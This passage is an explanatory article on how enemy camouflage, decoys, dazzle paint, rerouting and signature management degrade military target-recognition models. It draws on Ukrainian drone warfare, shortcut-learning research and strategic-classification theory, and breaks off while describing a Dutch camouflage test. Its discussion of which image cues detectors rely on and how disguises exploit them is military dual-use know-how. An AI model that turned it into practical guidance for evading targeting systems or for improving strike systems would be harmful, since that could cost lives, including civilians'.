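# How Enemy Adaptation Degrades Military Target Recognition Models

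## What a recognition model learns and what an enemy can change

Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find objects in sensor data and assign them to classes such as truck, tank or aircraft. The data may come from ordinary cameras, thermal cameras (which record heat) or radar. Armed forces want this software because their sensors collect more footage than their analysts can watch. The software relies on a recognition model, which developers train on images that people have labelled. The force that uses the model (the fielding side) then runs it on new, unlabelled images. The model works best when these resemble the training images. Any difference between the two sets is called a distribution shift, and in war the enemy has a strong incentive to cause one.

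Ukrainian forces have been destroying Russian supply trucks on roads that military and civilian vehicles share, and since the spring of 2026 their drones have included the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene aircraft with a reported price of $6,000, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that, according to Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes, the system was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. In a simplified example based on this campaign, a drone follows such a road and a model searches its video for military trucks among the lorries, buses and cars.

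### From image to alert

People first draw a box around each vehicle in many frames and label it with a class name. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, usually millions of them, until its own boxes and names match the human ones as often as possible. Nobody gives the model a definition of a truck. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the algorithm "will learn for itself how to associate the features" with the labels. For a truck, those features might be green paint, the texture of a canvas cover, the outline of the cab, the engine's heat in a thermal image, or surroundings such as a dirt track or other trucks in a convoy.

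"Truck" therefore means whatever the labellers put under that name. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) used drone videos from Telegram, X and YouTube and sorted vehicles into three classes. Its truck class included both fuel trucks and general-purpose trucks. Datasets also vary enormously in size. The one in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) has 1,700 drone images. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that Avengers AI Labs, the Ukrainian platform for training drone software, holds more than 5 million annotated battlefield frames.

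Once the drone is flying, the model takes in each video frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 on a box labeled "military truck" means an 80% chance that the label is right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of its 0.8 detections are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection on unfamiliar data, warns that calibration often fails when the data differ from the training data. Scores can then be too high for wrong detections or too low for correct ones.

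A score also depends on which classes the model has to choose from. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a scenario in which a classifier trained on 20 classes from a naval reference database is shown a whaling ship. It gives 28% to "training ship", a fairly civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military one. A map of the pixels behind each score points to the whaler's harpoon as the reason for the "patrol boat" score, and the operator can use this to resolve the ambiguity.

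The side using the model sets a cut-off score, and detections that score above it become alerts. A lower cut-off finds more trucks but also flags more buses. An operator reviews each alert and decides what to do. According to RFE/RL, the operator of a Hornet drone reportedly selects an object that the software may have flagged, and the drone completes the attack itself. Some experts suspect that the Hornet can also pick targets without an operator. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation programme, denies this and says that a human always authorises the strike.

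### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under the drone in a day and 100 of them are military trucks. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any model.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| All vehicles | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the share it doesn't find, 20%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real targets, here 80 out of 120, or 67%.

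If the enemy repaints his trucks so that only 50 of the 100 set off an alert, and civilian traffic stays the same, recall falls to 50% and precision to 56% (50 out of 90). The operator sees only that alerts have dropped from 120 yesterday to 90 today, which could equally be the result of a quiet day on the road. The missed trucks don't show up as low scores either, because a detector scores only what it detects, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes about object detection in general. To calculate recall, someone has to know from another source how many trucks there were.

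Researchers usually report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how well a model finds, locates and names objects. It is calculated by averaging precision across levels of recall and then across classes. A predicted box typically counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

Recognition models can score poorly on military footage even before an enemy has reacted to them. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight types of publicly available detector on unpublished recordings from military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, and the best score was close to 30. None had been trained on military footage, and the team concluded that such training is still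 crucial. A military that uses these models therefore needs pictures of the enemy's actual vehicles, which can only show how those vehicles have looked so far.

### Cues that merely accompany a target

Training rewards a model for matching the labels, however it does so. If nearly every military truck in the training images is green and nearly every civilian lorry is some other colour, the model can score well by labelling anything green and roughly oblong a military truck. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut because it does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. The paper cites networks that recognise cows on grass but fail to recognise them at the beach, and a pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined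 that with how common pneumonia was there.

Ordinary testing does not expose this problem. Developers normally split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so any coincidence in the collection ends up in both. A model that has learned to identify trucks by their green color will pass a test full of green trucks. More data of the same kind doesn't help much either, because even very large datasets contain many shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

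Neural networks seem to favour simple cues. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and the networks tended to rely on the simple ones, such as colour. Green paint is one such cue. De Cubber thinks forest green and the "Z" that Russian forces paint on their vehicles would be obvious inputs for a recognition model in Ukraine. This is an expert's inference, and nobody has published an inspection of a fielded model that would confirm it.

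Image networks may rely less on surface texture than was commonly thought after earlier work by Geirhos, which suggested that they use texture where people use shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* by removing one kind of cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed texture away, but 28% when they cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. Networks with more modern training kept 62 to 65% in the shuffled condition, and people kept 76%. However, models trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A drone's view of a road resembles both ordinary photographs and aerial images, so a military would have to run this kind of test on its own model to learn which cues it uses.

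The clearest military example comes from MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images of military vehicles that is still a standard benchmark. Networks routinely score above 90% on it. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground. They replaced these regions with noise in every combination, recorded how the score for the correct class changed, and averaged the changes to get each region's contribution, known as its Shapley value. In eight networks with test accuracies from 93% to 98%, the ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total. In the most accurate network, the ground contributed more than the vehicle did. The ground had differed slightly between vehicle types when the images were collected, and the networks had learned those differences.

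Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, moved everyday objects onto new natural backgrounds without altering the objects. Across five detectors, the number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%, while false detections fell. The detector with the steepest rise in misses still kept 89% of its average precision over the range of backgrounds, so that score alone would have made the damage look modest. The analysis also suggests that the detectors mostly failed to propose the object at all, rather than proposing it with a low score. If so, lowering the score cut-off would recover few of the lost objects. The test images were composites of household and street objects, which are quite different from trucks on a road, but the researchers found the same behaviour in unaltered photographs.

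An enemy can easily change a cue that merely accompanies the target. A truck can carry the same load after it is repainted, but it can't so easily do without its wheels, its length or a warm engine. The side fielding the model might respond by training it on a broader idea of a truck, but that idea can only be so broad. De Cubber gives the example of a model trained on military buses, which must not generalize to school buses. This is a problem on roads that military and civilian vehicles share, because a military truck and a civilian one may be the same make and differ mostly in paint and markings.

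### The enemy's four means

At the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, sort an enemy's options by the error he wants. Hiding aims at false negatives, which are misses, and deception with decoys aims at false positives, which are false alerts. A third possible error is a wrong class, where the model finds the vehicle and misnames it. The means themselves come down to four:

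- Decoys are objects made to pass for real targets, an inflatable tank for example, and they aim at false alerts.
- Camouflage changes how a real vehicle looks, with netting, branches or paint (some Russian trucks now wear stripes), and it aims at a miss.
- Signature management reduces, alters or imitates whatever an object presents to a sensor, including its heat, radar return and radio emissions, and it aims at a miss or a wrong class.
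- Changed tactics, such as driving singly among civilian traffic instead of in convoy, remove the context the model has learned and aim at a miss.

The categories overlap, since camouflage is strictly one form of signature management. The errors overlap too, because a military truck that the model labels "civilian lorry" raises no alert and is therefore a miss for the operator. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, people review every positive detection, and a flood of false alerts uses up their time until the side fielding the system has to ignore it. On a road with civilians on it, a false alert that gets past the reviewer can also lead to civilian deaths.

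### How to read a report from the field

Claims that one side has fooled the other's AI are common in war reporting, and they rest on very different kinds of evidence. A three-step scale helps to sort them:

1. The enemy tried it. A photograph of a painted truck is enough to establish this.
2. It fooled a person. Somebody saw the opposing side react as though the deception were real.
3. It fooled an automated model. This takes the model's own output, or a test of that same model, together with knowledge of what was really there.

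An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes a deception that worked on people. In January 2025 its author made a fake radio call at Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a trench whose status the Ukrainians did not know. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers leaving a bunker to search the trench. The author now runs a company that makes decoys and has a commercial interest in their fooling machines too, but he presents the effect on automated classifiers as his proposal and says he has not observed it.

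Official statements sometimes go further without giving evidence. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, discussed the tyres that Russian crews had laid on aircraft wings. RFE/RL quotes her as saying that "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She was well placed to know, but her claim comes without a named model, a test or an error rate, so it falls short of the third step.

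Evidence that meets the third step rarely becomes public, and secrecy is the obvious reason. A force that published its model's misses would tell the enemy which disguise to use. Brave1's spokesman confirmed to RFE/RL that the Russians keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give specifics. Even the British companies that Ukraine is admitting to Avengers AI Labs will work with data released after a delay, and Livingstone reports that they cannot download the underlying dataset.

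The operator's involvement also makes it hard to attribute errors to the model. When a drone hits a decoy, an outside observer can't tell whether the model raised the alert, the operator chose the object himself, or both made the same mistake. The observer has even less evidence when a striped truck gets through. The model may have missed it, the operator may have rejected the alert, or no drone may have come by.

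Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know what was in front of the sensor and can read every score. But the researchers also choose the models and targets, and a model's result in one setting can be a poor guide to its performance in another. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a single general-purpose classifier on vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It classified 81% of the vehicles correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, a difference the team attributed to video quality.

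## How enemy adaptation differs from natural drift

Natural drift is change that lowers a model's accuracy without anyone intending it to. Examples include the poor video that brought that classifier down to 45%, snow, dust on a lens, and a move from forest to open steppe. If the enemy causes the change so that recognition fails, it is adversary-induced shift. One image may not be enough to tell the two apart, since a truck covered in snow can look much like a truck painted white. They differ in how the next change comes about, which some notation makes precise.

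### Where each change enters the data

Let x be the sensor's image of an object and its surroundings, and let y be the object's true class, here either "truck" (meaning a military truck) or "other". The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of image and class. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between this distribution in training and in use.

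There are two equally valid ways to split the joint distribution, p(x)p(y|x) and p(y)p(x|y). The second is convenient when a model has to infer causes from their effects, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023). Medical diagnosis is the usual example, because the disease produces the symptoms. Target recognition is similar, because a truck looks the way it does because it is a truck. So the useful split is

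p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x|y)

where p(y) is how common each class is and p(x|y) is the range of appearances within a class. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "prior probability shift" for a change in p(y) alone and "concept shift" for a change in p(x|y) alone. *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (2023) has "conditional shift" for a change in p(x|y), which is the better name here, since nobody's concept of a truck has changed.

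Camouflage and signature management change p(x|truck). Decoys work on the other class. An inflatable truck belongs to "other", so putting out decoys adds truck-like images to p(x|other) and changes what a truck-like image implies. Bayes' rule gives the chance that such an image really shows a truck:

p(truck|x) = p(truck)p(x|truck) ÷ [p(truck)p(x|truck) + p(other)p(x|other)]

Decoys raise the last term, so the chance falls even though the real trucks look the same as before. Changes in tactics alter p(y) when trucks take another road or travel at another hour. They also alter p(x|truck) when trucks leave their convoys, because the convoy was part of the image.

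The invented day on the road from the previous section, with 100 military trucks among 1,000 vehicles, shows the effect of each change on its own:

| Enemy's change | What shifts | Trucks flagged | False alerts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 80 of 100 | 40 | 80% | 67% |
| Repaints his trucks | Look of trucks | 50 of 100 | 40 | 50% | 56% |
| Sets out 50 decoys, of which the model flags 40 | Look of other objects | 80 of 100 | 80 | 80% | 50% |
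| Sends half his trucks by another road | Share of trucks | 40 of 50 | 40 | 80% | 50% |

Decoys and rerouting both cut precision to 50%, but after rerouting the model still tells trucks from lorries exactly as well as before. An enemy can also use several of these tactics in the same week. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought simultaneous changes in p(y) and p(x|y) were rare and considered them "impossible to solve".

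### A change that depends on the model

Natural drift can alter the same terms. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give the example of a car detector whose developers used only pictures from sunny days, and which then meets rain and snow. Holiday traffic changes p(y) as surely as rerouting does. To tell the two kinds of shift apart, one has to ask what tomorrow's distribution depends on. If f is the model now in use, then

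- under natural drift, the next p(x, y) depends on the current one and on season, terrain, traffic and sensor wear;
- under adversary-induced shift, the next p(x, y) also depends on f, as the enemy understands it, and on what each disguise would cost him.

Enemy adaptation depends on which model is in use, while natural drift does not. If the fielding side replaced f with a model that ignores paint and looks for engine heat, winter would still arrive on the same date, but an enemy who learned of the replacement would have good reason to stop buying paint and start shielding engines. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), a paper on spam filters, drew this distinction. It said that learning methods built for drifting data allow the data to change over time, but do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself".

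The enemy doesn't need a copy of f to fool it, because he can see which of his trucks burn and guess the rest from general knowledge. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that zebra-striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data, so a model may not recognise one. Anybody who knows roughly how these models are built could work that out.

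Some cases fall between enemy adaptation and natural drift. A convoy that waits for fog before setting out is using natural conditions as a disguise. According to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times, the Pentagon's targeting platform, Maven, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Camouflage can also predate the model. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He gave no measurements. Some of that camouflage is probably not a response to any model, since soldiers were hiding vehicles from human observers long before drones carried recognition software.

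A US Air Force test shows how badly a model can do with no enemy involved. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program first searched for one surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed the scene at an angle. The testers then had it search for several missiles, using a second sensor that looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data. Air Force Times, which dates the test to 2021, describes the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", but Simpson mentioned only a new sensor, a new angle and more missiles. He also didn't say how many images the test used or what counted as a correct answer, so the figures are rough.

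Nobody had hidden those missiles, so neither a collapse in accuracy nor a confident wrong answer proves deception. The likely remedy was to train the model on more overhead images, which is simple but not necessarily easy. Such images can be scarce, because a military may have many images of one type and very few of another. But a missile seen from above will look much the same next month, so the new training would stay useful.

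### What a disguise is worth

How the enemy responds depends on how much a disguise costs and how much it saves. In an invented example, a $100,000 truck has a 4% risk of being destroyed on each supply trip, and $500 of paint cuts that risk to 2%. The expected loss per trip falls from $4,000 to $2,000, so the paint saves a net $1,500 on the first trip. The enemy would therefore come out ahead even if the side using the recognition model deployed a retrained one the next morning. If the paint keeps working for ten trips, the truck's chance of surviving all of them rises from 66% to 82%, which is worth about $15,200.

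He doesn't have to be sure that the paint works. If he thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of having any effect, the expected saving on the first trip is $500, which is what he paid, and any further trips are profit. Painting a whole fleet on a hunch can therefore be sensible. This is another reason why a photograph of striped trucks is weak evidence that stripes fool anything.

The incentive also grows with the model's success. If drones were destroying 8% of trucks per trip and the paint again halved the risk, painting would save $4,000 on the first trip instead of $2,000. A real commander would also consider the driver and the cargo, which strengthen the case for painting. Against that, he would weigh the days in the workshop and the danger that his own side fires on an unfamiliar vehicle.

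### What this does to the errors

An enemy who thinks this way will start with his most valuable equipment. For an air-defence launcher worth $5 million, $500 of paint breaks even if it lowers the risk of loss by one hundredth of a percentage point. He has no reason to repaint civilian lorries, so the new errors fall mostly on military targets and are hard to see in an average over all vehicles. In the repainting row of the table, recall drops by 30 percentage points, but the share of all 1,000 vehicles that the model judges correctly falls only from 94% to 91%. Fog makes both trucks and buses harder to see, so checking whether the model also does worse on objects the enemy has left alone can help to distinguish enemy adaptation from natural drift.

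Enemy adaptation can also be abrupt. A depot could repaint its trucks in a night or two, whereas leaves take weeks to fall. But a sudden change only hints at enemy action, because a first snowfall is sudden too, and the Air Force program switched from one sensor to the other in a single step.

A disguise that works against one drone is likely to work against every drone with the same version of the model, because the copies share the same blind spots. By contrast, a scratched lens affects one drone, and bad weather affects every drone in the area but not those on another front. Suppose that two drones each miss half of the repainted trucks. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same truck a quarter of the time. If they run the same software and see the truck from a similar angle, that figure could be close to half, so the second drone would detect few of the trucks that the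 first one missed.

Finally, the problem may start again after each update. Retraining a model on snow scenes should help every winter, but retraining it on zebra stripes gives the enemy a reason to try something else. Humphreys told RFE/RL that any one paint job would work only briefly for this reason. A later photograph shows a Russian truck with black-and-white swirls instead of stripes, though there is no public evidence that a change in Ukraine's software prompted the new pattern.

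### Theories in which the data respond to the model

Computer scientists have studied this problem for more than twenty years, mostly with spammers, students and loan applicants in mind. Three lines of work are useful here, although each relies on some assumptions that don't hold in war.

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game, and listed camouflage against aerial surveillance as a similar arms race. Their filter weighted each word by how much more common it was in spam than in legitimate mail, and blocked a message if the total weight exceeded a limit. The spammer looked for the cheapest set of changes that would bring the total below that limit, and made them only if they cost less than he stood to gain, the same calculation as with the $500 of paint.

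In one experiment, a spammer could add up to 20 words to each of 481 spam messages. These additions raised the number of spam messages the filter missed from 94 to all 481, while its false alarms among 2,412 legitimate messages stayed at two. The researchers then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's strategy by calculating which spam messages he might have altered to produce the one it was checking. This filter missed 93 spam messages and raised no false alarms.

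So a defender who can predict the response may be able to undo nearly all of the damage. But in this experiment each side knew the other's costs and the spammer knew the filter, which Dalvi and colleagues admitted was unlikely in practice. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how he could learn enough about a classifier to attack it. A spammer can test a filter with a few emails, but a truck fleet has to lose trucks to test a recognition model, and the surviving drivers can't tell what saved them. The 2004 experiment also kept the share of spam fixed and left legitimate messages unaltered, so it has no counterpart to rerouting or decoys.

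When the researchers let the game continue for many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. This happened because the words the spammer added in one round stopped looking innocent, so he dropped them, and they then became useful again. Old paint could likewise become effective again if developers discarded their older training images.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who find out can buy books that nobody reads. In the model, a "jury" publishes a classifier and a "contestant" then changes his features at a cost that both know. Acceptance raises his payoff from −1 to 1, so he makes the change only if it costs less than 2. A jury that anticipates this can, for instance, require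 more books than a family would buy just to get in. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get close to the best classifier for some simple cost functions, but even a good approximation is computationally intractable for cost functions in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) considers a weaker, local kind of optimum instead.

The model by Hardt and colleagues partly applies to military targeting. Painting a truck doesn't change what it is, just as unread books don't make a better pupil. But no army publishes its classifier or knows exactly what resources the other side needs for a disguise. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy would protect a classifier for long, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from its decisions. A burnt-out truck is evidence of one such decision, though the evidence is noisy. They also argued against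 treating the classifier's designer and the people it classifies as pure opponents, since a good college and a good student both benefit from a correct decision. Among the drivers a targeting model classifies, only civilians have a comparable interest in being classified correctly.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, offer the most general theory. They need no particular cost function and assume only that using a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data D(θ). Their introductory example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges more interest and so makes default more likely. The quantity to minimise is the performative risk, the model's average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

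PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining means fitting each new model to the data that result from using the previous one. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and the data change little enough in response to the model. Specifically, ε must be below γ/β, where ε limits how far the data move when the model changes, γ measures how steeply the bowl curves, and β measures how quickly its slope can vary. They also simulated loan applicants who could alter three of the ten features in a credit dataset. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly but failed to settle when they reacted strongly.

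Two of these assumptions are doubtful in war. The first is that D doesn't change over time, so the same model always faces the same data. But an enemy who has studied a model for three months will probably have better disguises than he had in the first week. The second is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this kind of smoothness as the main difference from theories that model what each agent wants. But buying paint is close to an all-or-nothing decision, so a slight rise in recall could make it worth buying for an entire fleet at once.

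In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model must predict an outcome by choosing a number between 0 and 1, but the outcome is 0 if the number is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The same would happen to a model that flags only striped trucks and meets green ones, and is then retrained to flag only green trucks and meets striped ones. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to a broad family of learning algorithms, but still assumes that the deployed model determines the data distribution. A model could also be stable but inaccurate because the enemy has found a disguise that no amount of retraining on that sensor will defeat.

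### Does the cause matter?

When an operator is deciding whether to stop relying on a model this afternoon, the cause of its errors is irrelevant. The operator needs to know whether the model works today, and a model that misses half the trucks is equally unhelpful whether the reason is snow or stripes the enemy has added. Perdomo and colleagues also describe retraining as a common response to shifts "irrespective of cause".

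This argument is much weaker when deciding what to do next. Barboza and colleagues argue that changes with different causes can look similar in p(x, y) and still need different remedies. Their experiments used simulated data without an opponent, so they support the general point but provide little evidence about war in particular. In the table above, decoys and rerouting both lower precision to 50%, but developers need pictures of decoys to deal with the decoys, while rerouting requires someone to send the drones down another road.

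The cause of a drop in accuracy also affects how long a good test result will last after retraining. Suppose a retrained model finds 80% of trucks in a new test. If snow caused the earlier drop, that figure is a reasonable forecast for the rest of the winter, but if the enemy caused it by painting the trucks, the figure may hold only until they repaint them.

The objection also assumes that someone can see the model's performance, but the operator cannot see recall, as the previous section explained. The side fielding the model therefore has to decide where to look for missed targets, and a suspected cause helps it choose. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is an early attempt to distinguish drift caused by a model's own predictions from other drift.

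A wrong diagnosis can also delay the fix. The Air Force program needed pictures taken from overhead, and searching for enemy deception would only have made it take longer to get them.

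## Camouflage and paint against image recognition

To fix a model that misses disguised trucks, developers need to know what the disguise does to the image. Nets, painted white stripes and patterns computed to confuse software can all make a camera-based model fail, but they differ in how they do it, how much the enemy must know about the model, and whether they would fool a person looking at the same picture.

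### Covering, repainting and computing a pattern

Nets and branches hide parts of a vehicle. A model that has learned to find trucks by their wheels, cab and straight upper edge then has fewer of those features to use, and software cannot recover details that the camera did not capture. Human analysts have the same problem. The enemy needs no knowledge of recognition models to use nets, which armies had long before such models existed.

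Painting stripes on a truck does not change its wheels, length or outline, so a person will still recognize it. A model may not, because its training images contained no such surface. The effect depends on which cues the model uses. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for aerial images rely on texture more than those for everyday photographs. The same stripes could therefore greatly reduce one model's accuracy and hardly affect another's. To choose the stripes, the enemy only has to guess what the training images looked like.

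An adversarial pattern also leaves the outline in view, but it is computed by software to make a model err. Every patch of colour on an object raises or lowers the model's score a little, so a program that can query the model can search for a combination that lowers it a lot. The result often looks meaningless to people. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle with a patterned shell that a computer classified as a rifle, according to an Economist article republished in Spanish by Infobae. Such a pattern is fitted to the model used to compute it and may not work against another. It also has to work after printing, in sunlight and from odd viewing angles.

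The stripes on Russian trucks appear to be ordinary paint, applied on the theory that an unfamiliar surface might be enough to confuse image recognition. Nothing suggests that anyone used an algorithm to design them.

### The striped trucks

Photographs of the trucks began to circulate at the end of May 2026. Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence publication, reported a striped KamAZ on 30 May, according to Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. Two days later, Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described pictures of KamAZ and Ural heavy trucks. Some had roughly straight zebra stripes, others a swirling, leaf-like design. The white paint extended across most outside surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. Newdick could not tell whether the crews had applied it directly over the dark green or had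 also added black.

Both designs were therefore in circulation by 1 June, so the swirls were probably not a response to new Ukrainian software. Ukraine would first have had to collect pictures of zebra stripes, retrain its model and put it to use, and Russian crews would then have had to notice and repaint. A simpler explanation is that different workshops were trying different ideas.

The crews had good reason to try a countermeasure. The Hornet drones attacking them operate 30 to 180 kilometres behind the front and use Starlink satellite internet to resist jamming, according to Lrytas, a Lithuanian news site relaying a report by The Telegraph. Tochnyi, a group that tracks the war through open sources, identified 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. One Russian blogger said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet's guidance, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks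 in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which republishes a report by the broadcaster France 24. Bloggers don't speak for the Russian army, but the blogger's account is better evidence of intent than a photograph alone.

The case that it could work comes from the two engineers from the earlier sections. De Cubber told RFE/RL that if a drone's training data lacked such patterns, they "would certainly have an effect" on detection. Humphreys made a similar argument and added that developers would need thousands of pictures of painted vehicles to retrain the model. Both men were reasoning from how such models learn, and neither had tested one on a striped truck. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a summary on the website of Humphreys's Radionavigation Laboratory, has a more definite title than his remarks support.

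The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for warships in 1917. A submarine crew had to estimate a ship's speed and heading by eye before firing a torpedo, and bold shapes across the hull made that harder. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Ukrainian analysts objected that dazzle paint worked against optical rangefinders, on large ships and at long distances, and that machine vision follows entirely different principles. They are right that the naval logic doesn't carry over, because a drone's software doesn't judge a truck's heading the way a submarine crew judged a ship's. But Humphreys's argument doesn't depend on that logic, because the stripes can be missing from the training images even if they fail as an optical illusion.

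Even one of the Russian bloggers who reported the paint thought it was unlikely to affect modern algorithms, and said that only combat would show whether it did.

A more serious doubt is that, according to The Economist, people still fly most combat drones remotely, and stripes will hardly fool them. Newdick points out that the paint makes a truck far more conspicuous to the human eye, so it can only help where nobody is watching the video. He assumes it is meant for the search phase, when software scans the road and a person looks only at what it flags. RFE/RL notes that the Hornet's design could let one operator oversee several drones at once. Such an operator would depend heavily on alerts. Once the operator has picked a truck and the drone is diving at it, the software only has to follow that truck, and strong black-and-white contrast might make that easier.

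The paint's effect also depends on the sensor. Defense Express, as quoted by the military news site SOFX, said an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the stripes. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the paint would offer very little protection if the thermal camera does most of the detecting. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London was more cautious, because the paint might itself reduce the heat a truck gives off.

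Brave1 has said little more than that both sides keep adapting. Its spokesman told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster, but gave no figures. The remark implies that Ukraine has had to respond to some Russian camouflage, but not necessarily to the stripes.

The striped trucks are therefore at the first step of the evidence scale, where the enemy has tried something. To reach the third step, someone would have to fly a Hornet over painted and unpainted trucks and compare the alerts. Loss rates might be weaker evidence, but the press reports don't give the number of striped trucks on the roads or the number hit by drones.

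### Tyres on aircraft wings

Russian crews began laying old tyres on parked bombers and strike aircraft around August 2023. A satellite image of Engels-2 air base from 28 August shows a Tu-95MS bomber with tyres on its wings and on top of its fuselage. The website The War Zone was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse cruise missiles and drones with image-matching seekers.

An image-matching seeker compares its camera view with a stored picture of the target, and needn't contain a model trained on thousands of labelled aircraft. Tyres on an aircraft's wings might therefore defeat image matching but not a trained model. A stored picture of a clean wing will match a cluttered one less well, whereas a trained model might have learned to rely on the aircraft's cross-shaped outline, which a few dozen tyres hardly alter.

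In September 2024, Schuyler Moore said that many computer vision models have trouble with such tyres. She was giving an unclassified example in a wider discussion of AI models and data. Newdick treats her remark as confirmation of the theory, but it didn't address what Russian commanders intended or whether a Ukrainian weapon ever missed because of tyres. The tyres are therefore also at the first step of the scale.

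According to Newdick, Moore also observed that programmers could spend far too much time teaching software to handle one such trick and gain very little once the next appeared. This problem applies to paint as well.

### Nets and branches in a controlled test

There is better evidence for covering vehicles than for stripes or tyres, at least in the laboratory. In September 2026, Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, reported a direct test in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector to find and name 15 classes of military vehicle, using 360 images, 24 for each class, none showing a camouflaged vehicle.

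The team could find photographs of camouflaged vehicles for only seven of the classes. Six of these have tracks, a turret and a long barrel, among them the Leopard 2, M1A2 and T-90 tanks and two self-propelled howitzers. The seventh is the Fennek, a wheeled scout vehicle. The test set held 303 pictures from the web:

- 93 showed foliage, such as branches or hay.
- 141 showed netting.
- 69 showed multi-spectral covers, which armies use against several kinds of sensor at once. These pictures included only four of the classes.

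For comparison, the team used 190 pictures of the same seven classes without camouflage. Their version of mAP is stricter than the usual one because it averages results over overlap requirements from 50% to 95% of the combined area.

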